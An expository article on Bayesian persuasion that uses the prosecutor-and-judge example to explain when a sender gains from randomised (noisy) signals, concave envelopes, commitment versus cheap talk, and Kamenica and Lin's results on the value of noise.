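# Randomised signals in Bayesian persuasion, and what changes when the receiver's objective is nonlinear in the posterior

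## The sender, the receiver and the signal

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party can change another's decision by choosing what information she receives. Kamenica and Gentzkow gave the model its standard form in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), with methods close to those Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used to study repeated games. A sender picks a rule for producing evidence. A receiver, who knows the rule, sees the evidence, revises her beliefs and acts. The sender cannot pay the receiver or otherwise change her rewards, so he can influence her only through her beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow also had advertising, lobbying and financial disclosure in mind, but their leading example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict.

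The sender's best rule often involves chance. A sender who could reveal everything, or nothing, may do better with evidence that he has deliberately made unreliable, even though the receiver knows that he designed it to suit himself. The receiver in the standard model maximises expected utility: she averages the payoffs of each action, weighting them by her probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. This average is linear in the probabilities, so equal shifts in a probability always change it by equal amounts. Other receivers may weigh outcomes differently, for instance by dwelling on the worst ones. Whether randomised evidence is still useful to the sender then depends on easily overlooked details of the model.

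### The parts of the model

The *state* is the fact that matters to the decision and that neither party knows at first. In the courtroom it is guilt or innocence. Both parties start from the same *prior*, the probability of each state before any evidence arrives.

The sender chooses a *signal*, which consists of a set of possible *messages* and the probability of each message in each state. Kamenica and Gentzkow write π(s | ω) for the probability of message s when the state is ω. "Signal" here means the whole rule, although in ordinary speech it means the thing one receives. What the receiver observes when the signal is run is a message. For example, a medical test is a signal, and "positive" is one of its messages. Many economists call a signal an *experiment*.

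After seeing a message, the receiver works out her *posterior*, the probability she now gives to each state, and chooses an *action*. The receiver's payoff from action a in state ω is u(a, ω), and the sender's is v(a, ω), so the two may prefer different actions. The receiver takes the action with the highest expected u under her posterior. The sender foresees this and picks the signal with the highest expected v.

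The sender chooses the signal publicly, when he knows no more about the state than the receiver does. His choice alone therefore gives her no information about the state, and she learns only from the message, which she interprets knowing the signal that produced it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prior probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.3. The judge (the receiver) wants the correct verdict. The prosecutor (the sender) wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

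| | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge convicts | judge 1, prosecutor 1 | judge 0, prosecutor 1 |
| Judge acquits | judge 0, prosecutor 0 | judge 1, prosecutor 0 |

If the judge puts the probability of guilt at p, convicting earns her p on average and acquitting earns her 1 − p, so she convicts when p is at least one half. A judge who thought a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal would have a higher threshold, but the model would work in the same way. At exactly one half the two verdicts tie, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. This assumption is mostly a convenience. Without it, a prosecutor might want to bring the judge to a posterior just above one half, but there is no smallest number above one half, so he would have no best signal to choose.

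The judge would acquit on the prior alone. To change that, the prosecutor designs an investigation, choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Together, these choices make up his signal.

Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that he orders a single forensic comparison. It reports a match with probability 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if he is innocent. Picture 100 defendants like this one. Thirty are guilty, and 24 of them match. Seventy are innocent, and 28 of them match too. A judge who hears "match" is looking at one of 52 people, of whom 24 are guilty. Bayes's rule does the same sum with probabilities:

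Pr(guilty | match) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

On top stands the prior probability of guilt times the chance of the message given guilt. Underneath stands the same product added up over every state, which is the overall chance of the message. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's notation, where μ₀ is the prior and μₛ the posterior after message s, the general rule is

μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′)

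with the sum running over all states ω′. If the comparison reports no match, 6 guilty defendants remain among 48, and the posterior falls to 0.125.

The match raises the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.46, but she still acquits, so the prosecutor gains nothing from it. Her verdict depends on the test only through her posterior, so any other evidence that left her at 0.46 would have led to the same acquittal.

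### Commitment

In the model, the prosecutor can commit to a signal, which ordinary advocates often cannot do. He chooses the signal before he knows how it will turn out, and the judge then receives the message exactly as the signal produced it. He may order a weak test, but he may not hide the result or report a match where the laboratory found none. The judge can therefore interpret each message using the signal's probabilities, without guessing at the prosecutor's motives for sending it.

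Crawford and Sobel (1982) study *cheap talk* in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In this setting, a better-informed sender can say anything without penalty, and no rule fixed in advance binds him. Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that a prosecutor in this position has every reason to allege guilt each time, so the judge ignores him and always acquits.

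Commitment is a strong assumption, though in a courtroom the law partly enforces it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors had withheld a statement in which John Brady's companion admitted to the killing for which both men had been sentenced to death. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process, even if they act in good faith, when they suppress evidence that is favourable to the accused, requested by the defence, and material to guilt or punishment. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer evidence unfavourable to the accused anyway, so everything gets reported. The model fits real trials imperfectly because its prosecutor also chooses what evidence is produced, whereas a real prosecutor may have to disclose testimony from a witness he never called.

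Clinical trials are the other natural case. In *Clinical Trials*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that journals consider a trial for publication only if its investigators registered it publicly by the time the first patient consented to take part. A drug company that wants to publish therefore has to describe its design before it has any data, which is close to choosing a signal and then accepting whatever message it produces.

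This second case is weaker when it comes to reporting results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, note that companies also run trials after a drug's approval, do not pre-register them, and sometimes conceal or delay what they find. They cite DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who counted 4,209 trials that owed results to the US regulator and found that sponsors met the one-year deadline for 40.9 per cent of them. Dai and colleagues study a sender who commits to one public experiment and can then run more in private and publish only the favourable outcomes. If the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, he can remove the problem by making all of them uninformative and publishing every one, which proves that he has hidden nothing. If she is uncertain enough about the number, and he could gain by selective disclosure after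 running his best signal, he always gets less than he would under full commitment. The prosecutor is an exception, because some equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither party would gain by departing) still gives him the full-commitment payoff, however uncertain the judge is.

There are other reasons to think the commitment assumption is milder than it looks. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2010), in *Bayesian Persuasion Web Appendix*, let the sender see the message privately and withhold some or all of it, as long as what he discloses is verifiable. The outcomes are the same as before if the receiver has a single best action at every posterior. The receiver can assume the worst when she sees that the sender is withholding something, so he gains nothing by doing so. They also prove that no other communication game, including cheap talk, gives the sender more than he gets in their model,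 so the model sets an upper bound on what persuasion can achieve even when commitment fails.

### Three things called randomisation

Chance can enter this model in three places, and only one of them bears on whether a randomised signal is worth having.

The forensic comparison is a *noisy signal*, meaning that in at least one state it can send more than one message. An innocent defendant matches with probability 0.4 and doesn't with probability 0.6. A signal without noise sends one fixed message in each state. Economists call it *partitional* because it sorts the states into groups, one for each message. With only two states, a partitional signal either sends different messages for guilt and innocence, which is full disclosure, or sends the same message for both, which reveals nothing.

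A signal is noisy when the state alone does not determine the message, and this can happen without anyone randomising. Kamenica and Lin describe a school that grades its students by a fixed formula. Some of the attributes in the formula matter to employers or to the school, and others are irrelevant to both. If the irrelevant ones affect the grade, two students who are identical in every relevant attribute can receive different grades, so to an employer the grade is a noisy signal of quality. A prosecutor could get the same effect by letting the choice of laboratory depend on the defendant's date of birth.

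The prosecutor might instead use a lottery over signals, tossing a fair coin in open court to decide which investigation to run. He runs a conclusive test if it lands heads and no test if it lands tails. The conclusive test leads to conviction 30 per cent of the time and the absence of a test never does, so the lottery gives him a 15 per cent chance of conviction. He would do better to order the conclusive test outright, because his payoff from any such lottery is an average of the payoffs from the signals in it and cannot exceed the best of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe in a footnote that for any lottery over signals, some single signal leads to identical outcomes. Here that signal has three messages: "tested, guilty", "tested, innocent" and "not tested", the last with probability one half in either state. If the judge saw only a report and never learned how the coin fell, the coin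 would be part of the signal, and its effect would count as noise.

At a posterior of exactly one half, the judge is indifferent between the verdicts and could mix between them by tossing a coin. That would only reduce the prosecutor's chance of a conviction, and the rule for ties excludes it. Kamenica and Lin prove more generally that, in models with finitely many states and actions, the receiver never mixes when the sender is getting his best possible payoff, except for a set of payoff functions of measure zero. A receiver mixes only if she is indifferent, and the sender would have to be indifferent at the same posterior, since otherwise he would gain if she settled on the action he prefers. This coincidence is rare. When it does occur and there are three or more states, the sender can replace that posterior with two others at which she is still indifferent but he is not, and he gains when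 she breaks each tie in his favour.

Without noise in the signal, the prosecutor can either disclose nothing, in which case the judge never convicts, or disclose everything, in which case the judge convicts only the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The wrong kind of noise doesn't help him, as the forensic comparison showed, but Kamenica and Gentzkow found a noisy investigation that leads the judge to convict 60 per cent of the time, even though the judge knows exactly how it works. Why does this noise help the sender, and what must be true of the receiver for it to work?

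## How a noisy signal raises the sender's payoff

Noise helps the prosecutor because it gives him finer control over what the judge believes. Bayes's rule limits that control in only one way, which the forensic comparison already illustrates. Weighted by how often they occur, its posteriors of 24/52 after a match and 0.125 after no match average

0.52 × 24/52 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3

which is the prior. The same is true of every signal. Multiply the posterior on state ω after message s by the overall chance of s, and the result is π(s | ω) μ₀(ω), the chance that ω is the true state and the signal sends s. In any given state the chances of the messages sum to one, so adding this product up over all messages gives back μ₀(ω). No investigation, however cunning, can make the judge more suspicious on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes-plausible*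 if its average equals the prior.

### Building a signal from the posteriors

Bayes's rule restricts nothing else. Suppose the prosecutor writes down a list of posteriors that he would like the judge to hold, with the probability τ(s) that each should occur. If the list averages to the prior, he can produce it with the signal

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(s) / μ₀(ω)

The signal π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) τ(s) / μ₀(ω) produces the posteriors the sender wants. In each state ω, the message probabilities add up to one, because the sum of μₛ(ω) τ(s) over all messages is the average posterior, which equals μ₀(ω). The overall probability of message s is the sum of π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) over all states, which equals τ(s) because the probabilities in each posterior add up to one. By Bayes's rule, the posterior probability of ω after message s is therefore μₛ(ω) τ(s) / τ(s) = μₛ(ω).

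Game theorists call this result the *splitting lemma* because the signal splits the prior into several posteriors. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proves it in one line by writing down the same formula. The result is older than the persuasion literature. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) traces it to David Blackwell's 1951 work and to Aumann and Maschler.

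Without noise, the prosecutor can only leave the judge's belief at 0.3 or move it to 0 or 1. Any other combination of beliefs, such as 0.2 and 0.4 with equal probability, requires a noisy signal.

### The value function and its envelope

The prosecutor can now forget about laboratories and witnesses and choose posteriors directly. For that he needs to know what each posterior is worth to him. The *sender's value function* gives his expected payoff at each posterior μ, given the action â(μ) that the receiver takes there:

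v̂(μ) = the expected value of v(â(μ), ω) when ω has probabilities μ

The prosecutor's v̂ is 0 at every posterior below one half, where the judge acquits, and 1 at every posterior of one half or above, where she convicts. His payoff from a signal is the average of v̂ over the posteriors the signal produces.

With two states, we can draw the problem as a graph of v̂ against the probability of guilt. A signal with two posteriors gives two points on the graph, and the sender's payoff is the height, at the prior, of the chord (the straight line) joining them. For example, full disclosure gives the chord from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which has height 0.3 at a prior of 0.3. If the prosecutor discloses nothing, the posterior equals the prior, so the payoff is the height of the graph there, which is 0.

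Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's payoff from an optimal signal is the value at the prior of the *concave envelope* of v̂, the smallest concave function that lies on or above v̂. (A function is concave if no chord joining two points on its graph rises above the graph.) The sender gains by providing information exactly when the envelope is higher than v̂ at the prior. When there are two states, two posteriors are always enough, as *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) notes, because every point on the envelope lies on a chord of v̂'s graph.

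### The best investigation

The highest chord above 0.3 runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). Its height at μ is 2μ, so the prosecutor's expected payoff is 0.6. The posteriors are 0 and 0.5, and they average to 0.3 only if they occur with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula for π, the investigation returns "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent.

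Among 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones receive the signal "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent. The remaining 40 defendants are all innocent and receive the signal "innocent".

| Signal | Judge's posteriors | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.3 always | 0 |
| Forensic comparison | 0.46 for 52 defendants, 0.125 for 48 | 0 |
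| Full disclosure | 1 for 30 defendants, 0 for 70 | 30 |
| Best noisy signal | 0.5 for 60 defendants, 0 for 40 | 60 |

Full disclosure wastes the prosecutor's evidence because it makes the judge certain that a guilty defendant is guilty, when a probability of one half would be enough to convict. The forensic comparison also wastes evidence. When a defendant fails to match, the judge's probability of guilt is below one half, so guilty defendants who fail to match are acquitted.

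No signal can give the prosecutor more than 0.6, because the straight line 2μ lies on or above v̂ at every posterior. A signal's payoff is an average of v̂, so it cannot exceed the average of 2μ over the same posteriors. That average is always 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because the posteriors must average to the prior. In *The Persuasion Duality*, Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019) develop this argument into a general method for problems where the envelope is hard to draw, and they interpret the line as a set of prices. Here the price of a guilty defendant is two convictions, his own and that of one innocent defendant pooled with him. The price of an innocent defendant is zero, because there are already more of them than the prosecutor can get convicted. A signal is optimal only if the line touches v̂ at every posterior it produces. The line touches v̂ only at 0 and 0.5, so the prosecutor can reach 0.6 only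 with a signal that produces those two posteriors.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the correct verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had ignored it and acquitted everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of the solution hold much more widely. First, when the judge takes the action that the prosecutor likes least, she is certain that it is right. If some guilty defendants drew "innocent", the prosecutor could send "guilty" for them instead, which would make that message both more frequent and more convincing. Second, when the judge convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could send "guilty" for a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict.

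"Bayesian Persuasion" also proves that this kind of gain is common when the receiver has finitely many actions. Suppose there is a belief that the sender, if he held it privately, would want the receiver to act on instead of the prior. Suppose also that she strictly prefers her default action at the prior, as she does at almost every prior. Then some signal benefits him. The proof uses a signal that sometimes moves her belief slightly from the prior, away from the favourable belief. She still takes her default action there, so this shift doesn't lower his expected payoff overall, and Bayes plausibility lets the signal produce the favourable belief with some probability. In the prosecutor's case, the judge already acquits when the probability of guilt is 0.3, so he loses nothing when she becomes surer of innocence.

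### A linear objective with a nonlinear action

The argument so far relies on two facts. First, the posterior determines the receiver's action, so v̂ can be written as a function of the posterior. Second, the sender's payoff is the average of v̂ over posteriors, because the sender maximises expected utility and shares the receiver's prior.

This argument does not require the judge's objective to be linear in the posterior. She gets her threshold of one half by averaging payoffs, but she could also convict from one half upwards out of habit or because a statute told her to. The prosecutor's payoff would be the same step function of her posterior, and he would order the same investigation. A noisy signal can therefore work just as well on a receiver with a nonlinear objective, provided the posterior still determines her action.

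Kamenica and Gentzkow write that the prosecutor may benefit "so long as the judge's action is not linear in her beliefs". This requires her action to be nonlinear, but not her objective. Her expected payoff from either verdict is linear in the probability of guilt, but her action stays at "acquit" until that probability reaches one half, then jumps to "convict".

A different receiver separates the two. Replace the judge with an assessor who reports a number a between 0 and 1. Let the state ω be 1 for guilt and 0 for innocence, and let her payoff be −(a − ω)², so that she loses more the further her report is from the truth. At a posterior of p, her expected payoff is

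−p(1 − a)² − (1 − p)a² = −(a − p)² − p(1 − p)

For any fixed report a, the left-hand side is linear in p, so she maximises expected utility, just as the judge does. The right-hand side is highest when a = p, so she reports her posterior, which is also her expected value of the state.

Now let the prosecutor's payoff equal her report. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this pair of payoffs to illustrate a sender who cares only about the expected state. If he discloses nothing, she reports 0.3. Under full disclosure, she reports 1 for 30 per cent of defendants and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.3. The investigation that raised his payoff with the judge produces reports of 0.5 for 60 per cent and 0 for the rest, which also averages 0.3. His value function is a straight line, so every chord lies on it and every signal gives him the same expected payoff.

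The assessor and the judge have the same objective. If the assessor may report only 0 or 1, she earns −p from reporting 0 and −(1 − p) from reporting 1. Adding one to each gives the judge's payoffs from acquitting and convicting. The two differ only in the actions available to them, and intermediate cases show how much this matters. Suppose the assessor must report in tenths. She then chooses the tenth nearest to her posterior, and rounds up in a tie because ties go in the sender's favour. A signal that gives her a posterior of 0.25 or 0.35 with equal chances produces reports of 0.3 and 0.4, an average of 0.35. The prosecutor can do no better, because rounding never adds more than 0.05 to a posterior.

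| Reports allowed | Silence | Full disclosure | Best noisy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the judge) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tenths | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Hundredths | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.305 |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The objective is linear in all four rows. The value of noise falls as the steps in the assessor's response get smaller, and it disappears when she responds in exact proportion to her belief. This fits Kamenica and Gentzkow's remark that the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the set of actions grows.

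### Concave and convex value functions

The sender's value function can also be curved because his payoff is nonlinear in the receiver's action, even if that action is linear in the posterior. Suppose the assessor can report any number and reports her posterior p, and the prosecutor's payoff is the square of her report. His value function is then p², which is *convex*: its chords lie on or above its graph. Silence gives him 0.3² = 0.09. The signal with posteriors 0 and 0.5 gives him 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and full disclosure gives him 0.3. Spreading the posteriors further apart always raises the chord, so he does best with posteriors of 0 and 1.

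If the sender's payoff is the square root of the report, the ranking reverses. The value function is now concave, so every chord lies on or below its graph. The sender gets about 0.55 from staying silent, about 0.42 from the noisy signal, and 0.3 from full disclosure.

Kamenica and Gentzkow state the general rule: if v̂ is concave, silence is optimal at every prior, and if v̂ is convex, full disclosure is. In neither case does the sender need noise. Their example is a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The state ω is the socially best policy, and the politician, whose payoff is −(a − ω)², chooses its expected value. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, a compromise between the socially best policy and a fixed target ω* that is higher than any policy the politician can choose. He loses the square of the distance between his ideal and her choice. Apart from terms whose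 average is the same under every signal, his value function works out as

(2α − 1) × (expected state)²

The lobbyist's expected payoff is convex in the posterior when α is above one half, so a lobbyist whose preferred action depends mostly on the facts commissions a fully revealing study. When α is below one half, the payoff is concave and he commissions no study. When α is exactly one half, all studies give him the same expected payoff. The target ω* doesn't affect his choice, because its average effect on his payoff is the same whichever study he commissions.

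A lobbyist like this never commissions a deliberately vague study. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast this with the observation that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example. The last explanation requires no irrationality or cheating. If the politician could only approve or reject a project, her action would jump as the judge's does, and a noisy study could raise the lobbyist's payoff.

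Concavity and convexity are sufficient conditions, but the exact conditions are weaker. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that full disclosure is optimal whenever the straight line joining the sender's payoffs at certainty lies on or above v̂ everywhere. (With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.) The prosecutor's value function doesn't meet this condition, because at a posterior of one half the line is at 0.5 and v̂ is at 1. If the judge's threshold is raised to t, the best noisy signal gives the prosecutor a payoff of 0.3/t. At a threshold of 0.9 that is 0.33, barely more than the 0.3 from full disclosure, and if she convicts only when certain, a noisy signal does no better than full disclosure.

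Silence is optimal exactly when the envelope meets v̂ at the prior. For the prosecutor this happens at priors of one half or more, where the judge convicts without being told anything. Local concavity at the prior, which is how *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* paraphrases the condition, is not enough in general, because the envelope depends on the whole graph of v̂, including distant posteriors. The prosecutor's step function is flat around 0.3, and so locally concave there, yet silence is his worst choice at that prior.

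Noise can even account for the sender's entire payoff. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, constructs an example with two states and a decision-maker who has four actions and, again, maximises expected utility. The sender's value function is M-shaped. It is 0 at posteriors of 0, 1/2 and 1, and it peaks at 1/2 when the posterior is 1/4 or 3/4. At a prior of 1/2, revealing nothing and revealing everything both give the sender 0. A signal that sends one message with probability 1/4 in the first state and 3/4 in the second, and another message otherwise, always moves the posterior to 1/4 or 3/4, so the sender always gets 1/2.

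### The forerunner in repeated games

Aumann and Maschler found the concave envelope result in the 1960s while writing reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Forges, a main theme of that work was that if American forces used their information, they would also reveal it, which could be disastrous in the long run.

In Aumann and Maschler's model, two players with opposed interests play the same game repeatedly. One of them knows which of several payoff tables applies. The other doesn't, but she can learn from his moves. Only the long-run average payoff counts, and the payoffs from early rounds don't affect it, so the informed player can use his early moves as messages. Let u(p) be what he can secure per round by ignoring his information when the other player's belief is p. Aumann and Maschler proved that the most he can secure by using his information is the concave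 envelope of u at the prior.

Renault retells three standard examples, each with two equally likely tables. In one, u(p) is −p(1 − p), which is convex. The informed player should play the row that suits the true table, which reveals the table to his opponent, and he gets 0 a round instead of −1/4. In another, u(p) is p(1 − p), which is concave. Playing the row that suits the true table would let his opponent identify it and hold him to 0 from then on, so he does better to ignore what he knows and get 1/4 a round. In the third, u is M-shaped, like the one in Forges's persuasion problem, and ignoring the information and revealing it both yield 0. The informed player should instead choose a row at random once, picking Top with probability 3/4 under one table and 1/4 under the other, and then play it forever. His opponent's belief moves to 3/4 or 1/4, and the informed player gets 1 a round.

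*Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament* (Aumann, 2025) reprints a 1966 report that already treated these cases separately, with sections on a player who cannot benefit from his information in the long run, one who should disclose it, and one who should partially disclose it.

The two problems share the same mathematics but differ in some assumptions. Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state from the start and cannot commit to a rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that focusing on Nash equilibrium implicitly provides the commitment, which Forges thinks is disputable. She also points out that the upper bound, which follows immediately from averaging in persuasion, is much harder to prove in the repeated game. The bound doesn't hold there if the number of rounds is finite, because the informed player can exploit what he knows near the end, before his opponent has time to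 respond.

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend the result from long-run averages to any payoff that no finite number of rounds can affect. The most the informed player can guarantee is still the concave envelope, and he needs to release information only once, at the beginning. But the strategy they construct for his opponent works only if she knows his strategy, because she needs it to compute her posterior.

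## When a signal without noise does as well

The examples so far range from senders who have no use for noise to one whose whole payoff depends on it. To find out how common each case is, Kamenica and Lin consider all possible payoffs for the sender and receiver. They define the *value of noise* as what the sender loses if he may use only partitional signals. The *value of commitment* is what he loses if he cannot commit to a signal and must rely on cheap talk, assuming the equilibrium that is best for him.

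The prosecutor gets 0.6 from his best signal, 0.3 from his best partitional signal and nothing from cheap talk, so the value of noise to him is 0.3 and the value of commitment is 0.6. Kamenica and Lin prove that, with finitely many states and actions, these two values are almost always either both positive or both zero. Commitment can still help without noise, since a prosecutor who could commit but had to avoid noise would get 0.3 instead of nothing.

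### Why a partitional optimum needs no commitment

Full disclosure leaves the judge surer of guilt than she needs to be to convict. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor could label one of the 70 innocent defendants "guilty" along with those 30, and the judge would still convict all 31. He would gain a conviction, so full disclosure cannot be his best signal.

A prosecutor who would rather see innocent defendants acquitted does best with full disclosure, because mislabelling one would make him worse off. But he doesn't need commitment. The judge can take his word because he wouldn't mislabel an innocent defendant even if no rule stopped him.

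The general argument has the same form. Finitely many states can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so partitional signals can produce only finitely many posteriors. For almost all payoffs, the receiver has a single best action at each of these posteriors, and that action stays best if the posterior shifts slightly.

Suppose a partitional signal is optimal, but in some state the sender would prefer the action that follows one of his other messages. He could then send that message in this state with a small probability. The receiver's posteriors would shift slightly, her actions would not change, and he would gain, contradicting the signal's optimality. So in every state the sender likes the action he gets at least as much as any other action his messages could induce. He would send the same messages if he knew the state and had made no commitment, so the signal is also a cheap-talk equilibrium.

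To prove the converse, Kamenica and Lin start from a cheap-talk equilibrium that gives the sender the same payoff as his best signal. Apart from rare coincidences, the receiver doesn't mix between actions in this equilibrium. If the sender randomises between two messages in the same state, both must lead to the same action, because for almost all payoffs he strictly prefers one of any two actions in each state. He can therefore replace the two messages with one. Repeating this wherever he randomises gives him a partitional signal with the same payoff, so noise has no value.

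The theorem also gives economists a practical way to test whether commitment matters. They can compute the sender's best signals by linear programming and check whether any of them is partitional, instead of solving a cheap-talk game, which is often hard.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, find a similar link for a sender who knows the state and whose messages are verifiable. Without commitment, he can reproduce the outcome of an optimal signal if that outcome is deterministic and he has no incentive to depart from it once he knows the state. He cannot reproduce it if the outcome is random on a set of states that has positive probability. Such a prosecutor could prove guilt but not fake it, so he would get the 30 convictions from full disclosure but not the 30 that the optimal signal adds.

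### What "generically" leaves out

Kamenica and Lin state their theorem for *generic* payoffs. If every payoff lies between 0 and 1, each possible pair of payoff tables is a point in a cube with one dimension per entry. The courtroom example has two parties, two verdicts and two states, which give eight payoffs, so its cube has eight dimensions. A claim holds generically if the points where it fails have zero volume.

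One exception is a judge who convicts only when she is certain of guilt. Noise is then worthless to the prosecutor, but commitment is worth 0.3 because cheap talk still gives him nothing. The argument above fails because the judge is indifferent between the verdicts even at a posterior of 1, so a single mislabelled defendant would make her acquit everyone. If her threshold is even slightly below 1, noise has some value again:

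| Judge's threshold | Best signal | Value of noise | Value of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.333 |
| 0.99 | 0.303 | 0.003 | 0.303 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

At a threshold of t, commitment is worth 1/(1 − t) times as much as noise, and this ratio grows without limit as t approaches 1. The theorem links the cases where the values of commitment and noise are zero, but it doesn't limit the ratio between them otherwise.

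The gap can also go the other way. In another of Kamenica and Lin's examples, there are two equally likely states and three actions. The receiver takes action 1 if her probability of state 2 is below one third, action 3 if it is above two thirds, and action 2 in between. The sender's payoffs, with the scale set for convenience, are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
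| State 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The sender gets 1/2 from either silence or full disclosure. He gets 1 from a noisy signal that always sends the first message in state 1 and sends each of two messages with probability 1/2 in state 2. The posterior probability of state 2 is then 1/3 after the first message and 1 after the second.

The sender can get the same payoff from cheap talk. After the first message, the receiver is indifferent between actions 1 and 2 and chooses by tossing a fair coin. In state 2, the sender then expects ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1 from the first message, the same as from the second, so he is willing to randomise between the two messages as the signal requires. In state 1 he strictly prefers the first message. The value of noise is therefore 1/2, and the value of commitment is zero. This equilibrium relies on a coincidence, since the sender is also indifferent between actions 1 and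 2 at a posterior of 1/3. A small random change to the payoffs breaks this tie and typically gives commitment a tiny positive value, while the value of noise remains about 1/2.

The sender's value function in this example has no jumps, and Kamenica and Lin cite a result by Elliot Lipnowski that commitment doesn't help the sender in such cases. For a receiver who is trying to guess the state, Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, reach the stronger conclusion that either full disclosure or silence is optimal when the value function has no jumps, so noise doesn't help either. This result doesn't apply to the three-action example because its middle action is not a guess at either state.

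The judge does guess the state, and the prosecutor's value function jumps at her threshold. Kazıklı and colleagues work out exactly when such a sender needs noise, for any finite number of states. They find that noise can improve on the best partitional signal whether that signal reveals everything, something or nothing. They ignore noise that does not change what the receiver learns. For example, if the prosecutor chose at random between "guilty" and "culpable" for guilty defendants only, the signal would be noisy by definition, but the judge could treat the two words as one message.

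### How often noise has no value

Kamenica and Lin measure the share of the payoff cube in which commitment has no value, which by their theorem is also the share in which noise has no value. They do so because the theorem would be of little interest if noise were useless only in special cases, such as when the two parties have identical or exactly opposed preferences.

Suppose that in each state the sender names his favourite action. Each message then covers all the states in which he favours that action. If the receiver knows this and still finds every action he names best for her, she will comply. The sender then gets his favourite action in every state, so neither noise nor commitment can improve his outcome. Kamenica and Lin call such preferences *felicitous*.

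To find how common they are, write |A| for the number of actions and draw every payoff at random. Given the states in which the sender names a particular action, each of the |A| actions is equally likely to be best for the receiver, so the named action is best with probability 1/|A|. The messages cover separate sets of states, so these events are independent. If the sender names every action in at least one state, the receiver complies with all of his messages with probability

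(1/|A|) × (1/|A|) × … × (1/|A|) = 1/|A|^|A|

If the sender never names some of the actions, fewer conditions have to hold and the probability is higher, so the share is at least 1/|A|^|A|. With two actions and two states, the sender favours the same action in both states half the time, and preferences are felicitous with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8.

As the number of states grows, the share approaches 1/|A|^|A|. With many states, it becomes almost certain that each action is both parties' favourite in some state. With two actions and 20 states, the probability is already above 99 per cent. Suppose this holds and commitment has no value. Then some partitional signal is both optimal and a cheap-talk equilibrium. The signal must sometimes lead to each action, because the sender could otherwise gain by occasionally revealing a state in which both parties favour the missing one. A cheap-talk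 sender who can obtain every action will always ask for his favourite. The receiver complies, so the preferences are felicitous.

The limit is 1/4 with two actions, 1/27 with three and 1/256 with four. It is the same for every prior that gives each state positive probability. Kamenica and Lin obtain it in a February 2025 draft for payoffs drawn independently from any distributions without atoms (single values that have positive probability). So noise usually has some value when there are many states, and almost always does if there are also more than a few actions.

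These shares describe random payoff tables, but the preferences of real senders and receivers aren't random. A doctor and a patient, for example, want many of the same things, which should make felicitous preferences more common than independent draws suggest. Felicitous preferences also don't necessarily benefit the receiver. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7, the prosecutor could ask for a conviction every time, and the judge would agree without learning anything.

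The prosecutor ranks the verdicts in the same way whatever the state. Senders like him take up zero volume in the full cube, so Kamenica and Lin prove separately that the theorem holds for them. In cheap talk, such a sender would always choose the message that led to his favourite action, so different messages cannot lead to different actions. If commitment has no value for him, silence must already be optimal. So, generically, a sender with fixed preferences who can gain by providing any information can gain more by making it noisy.

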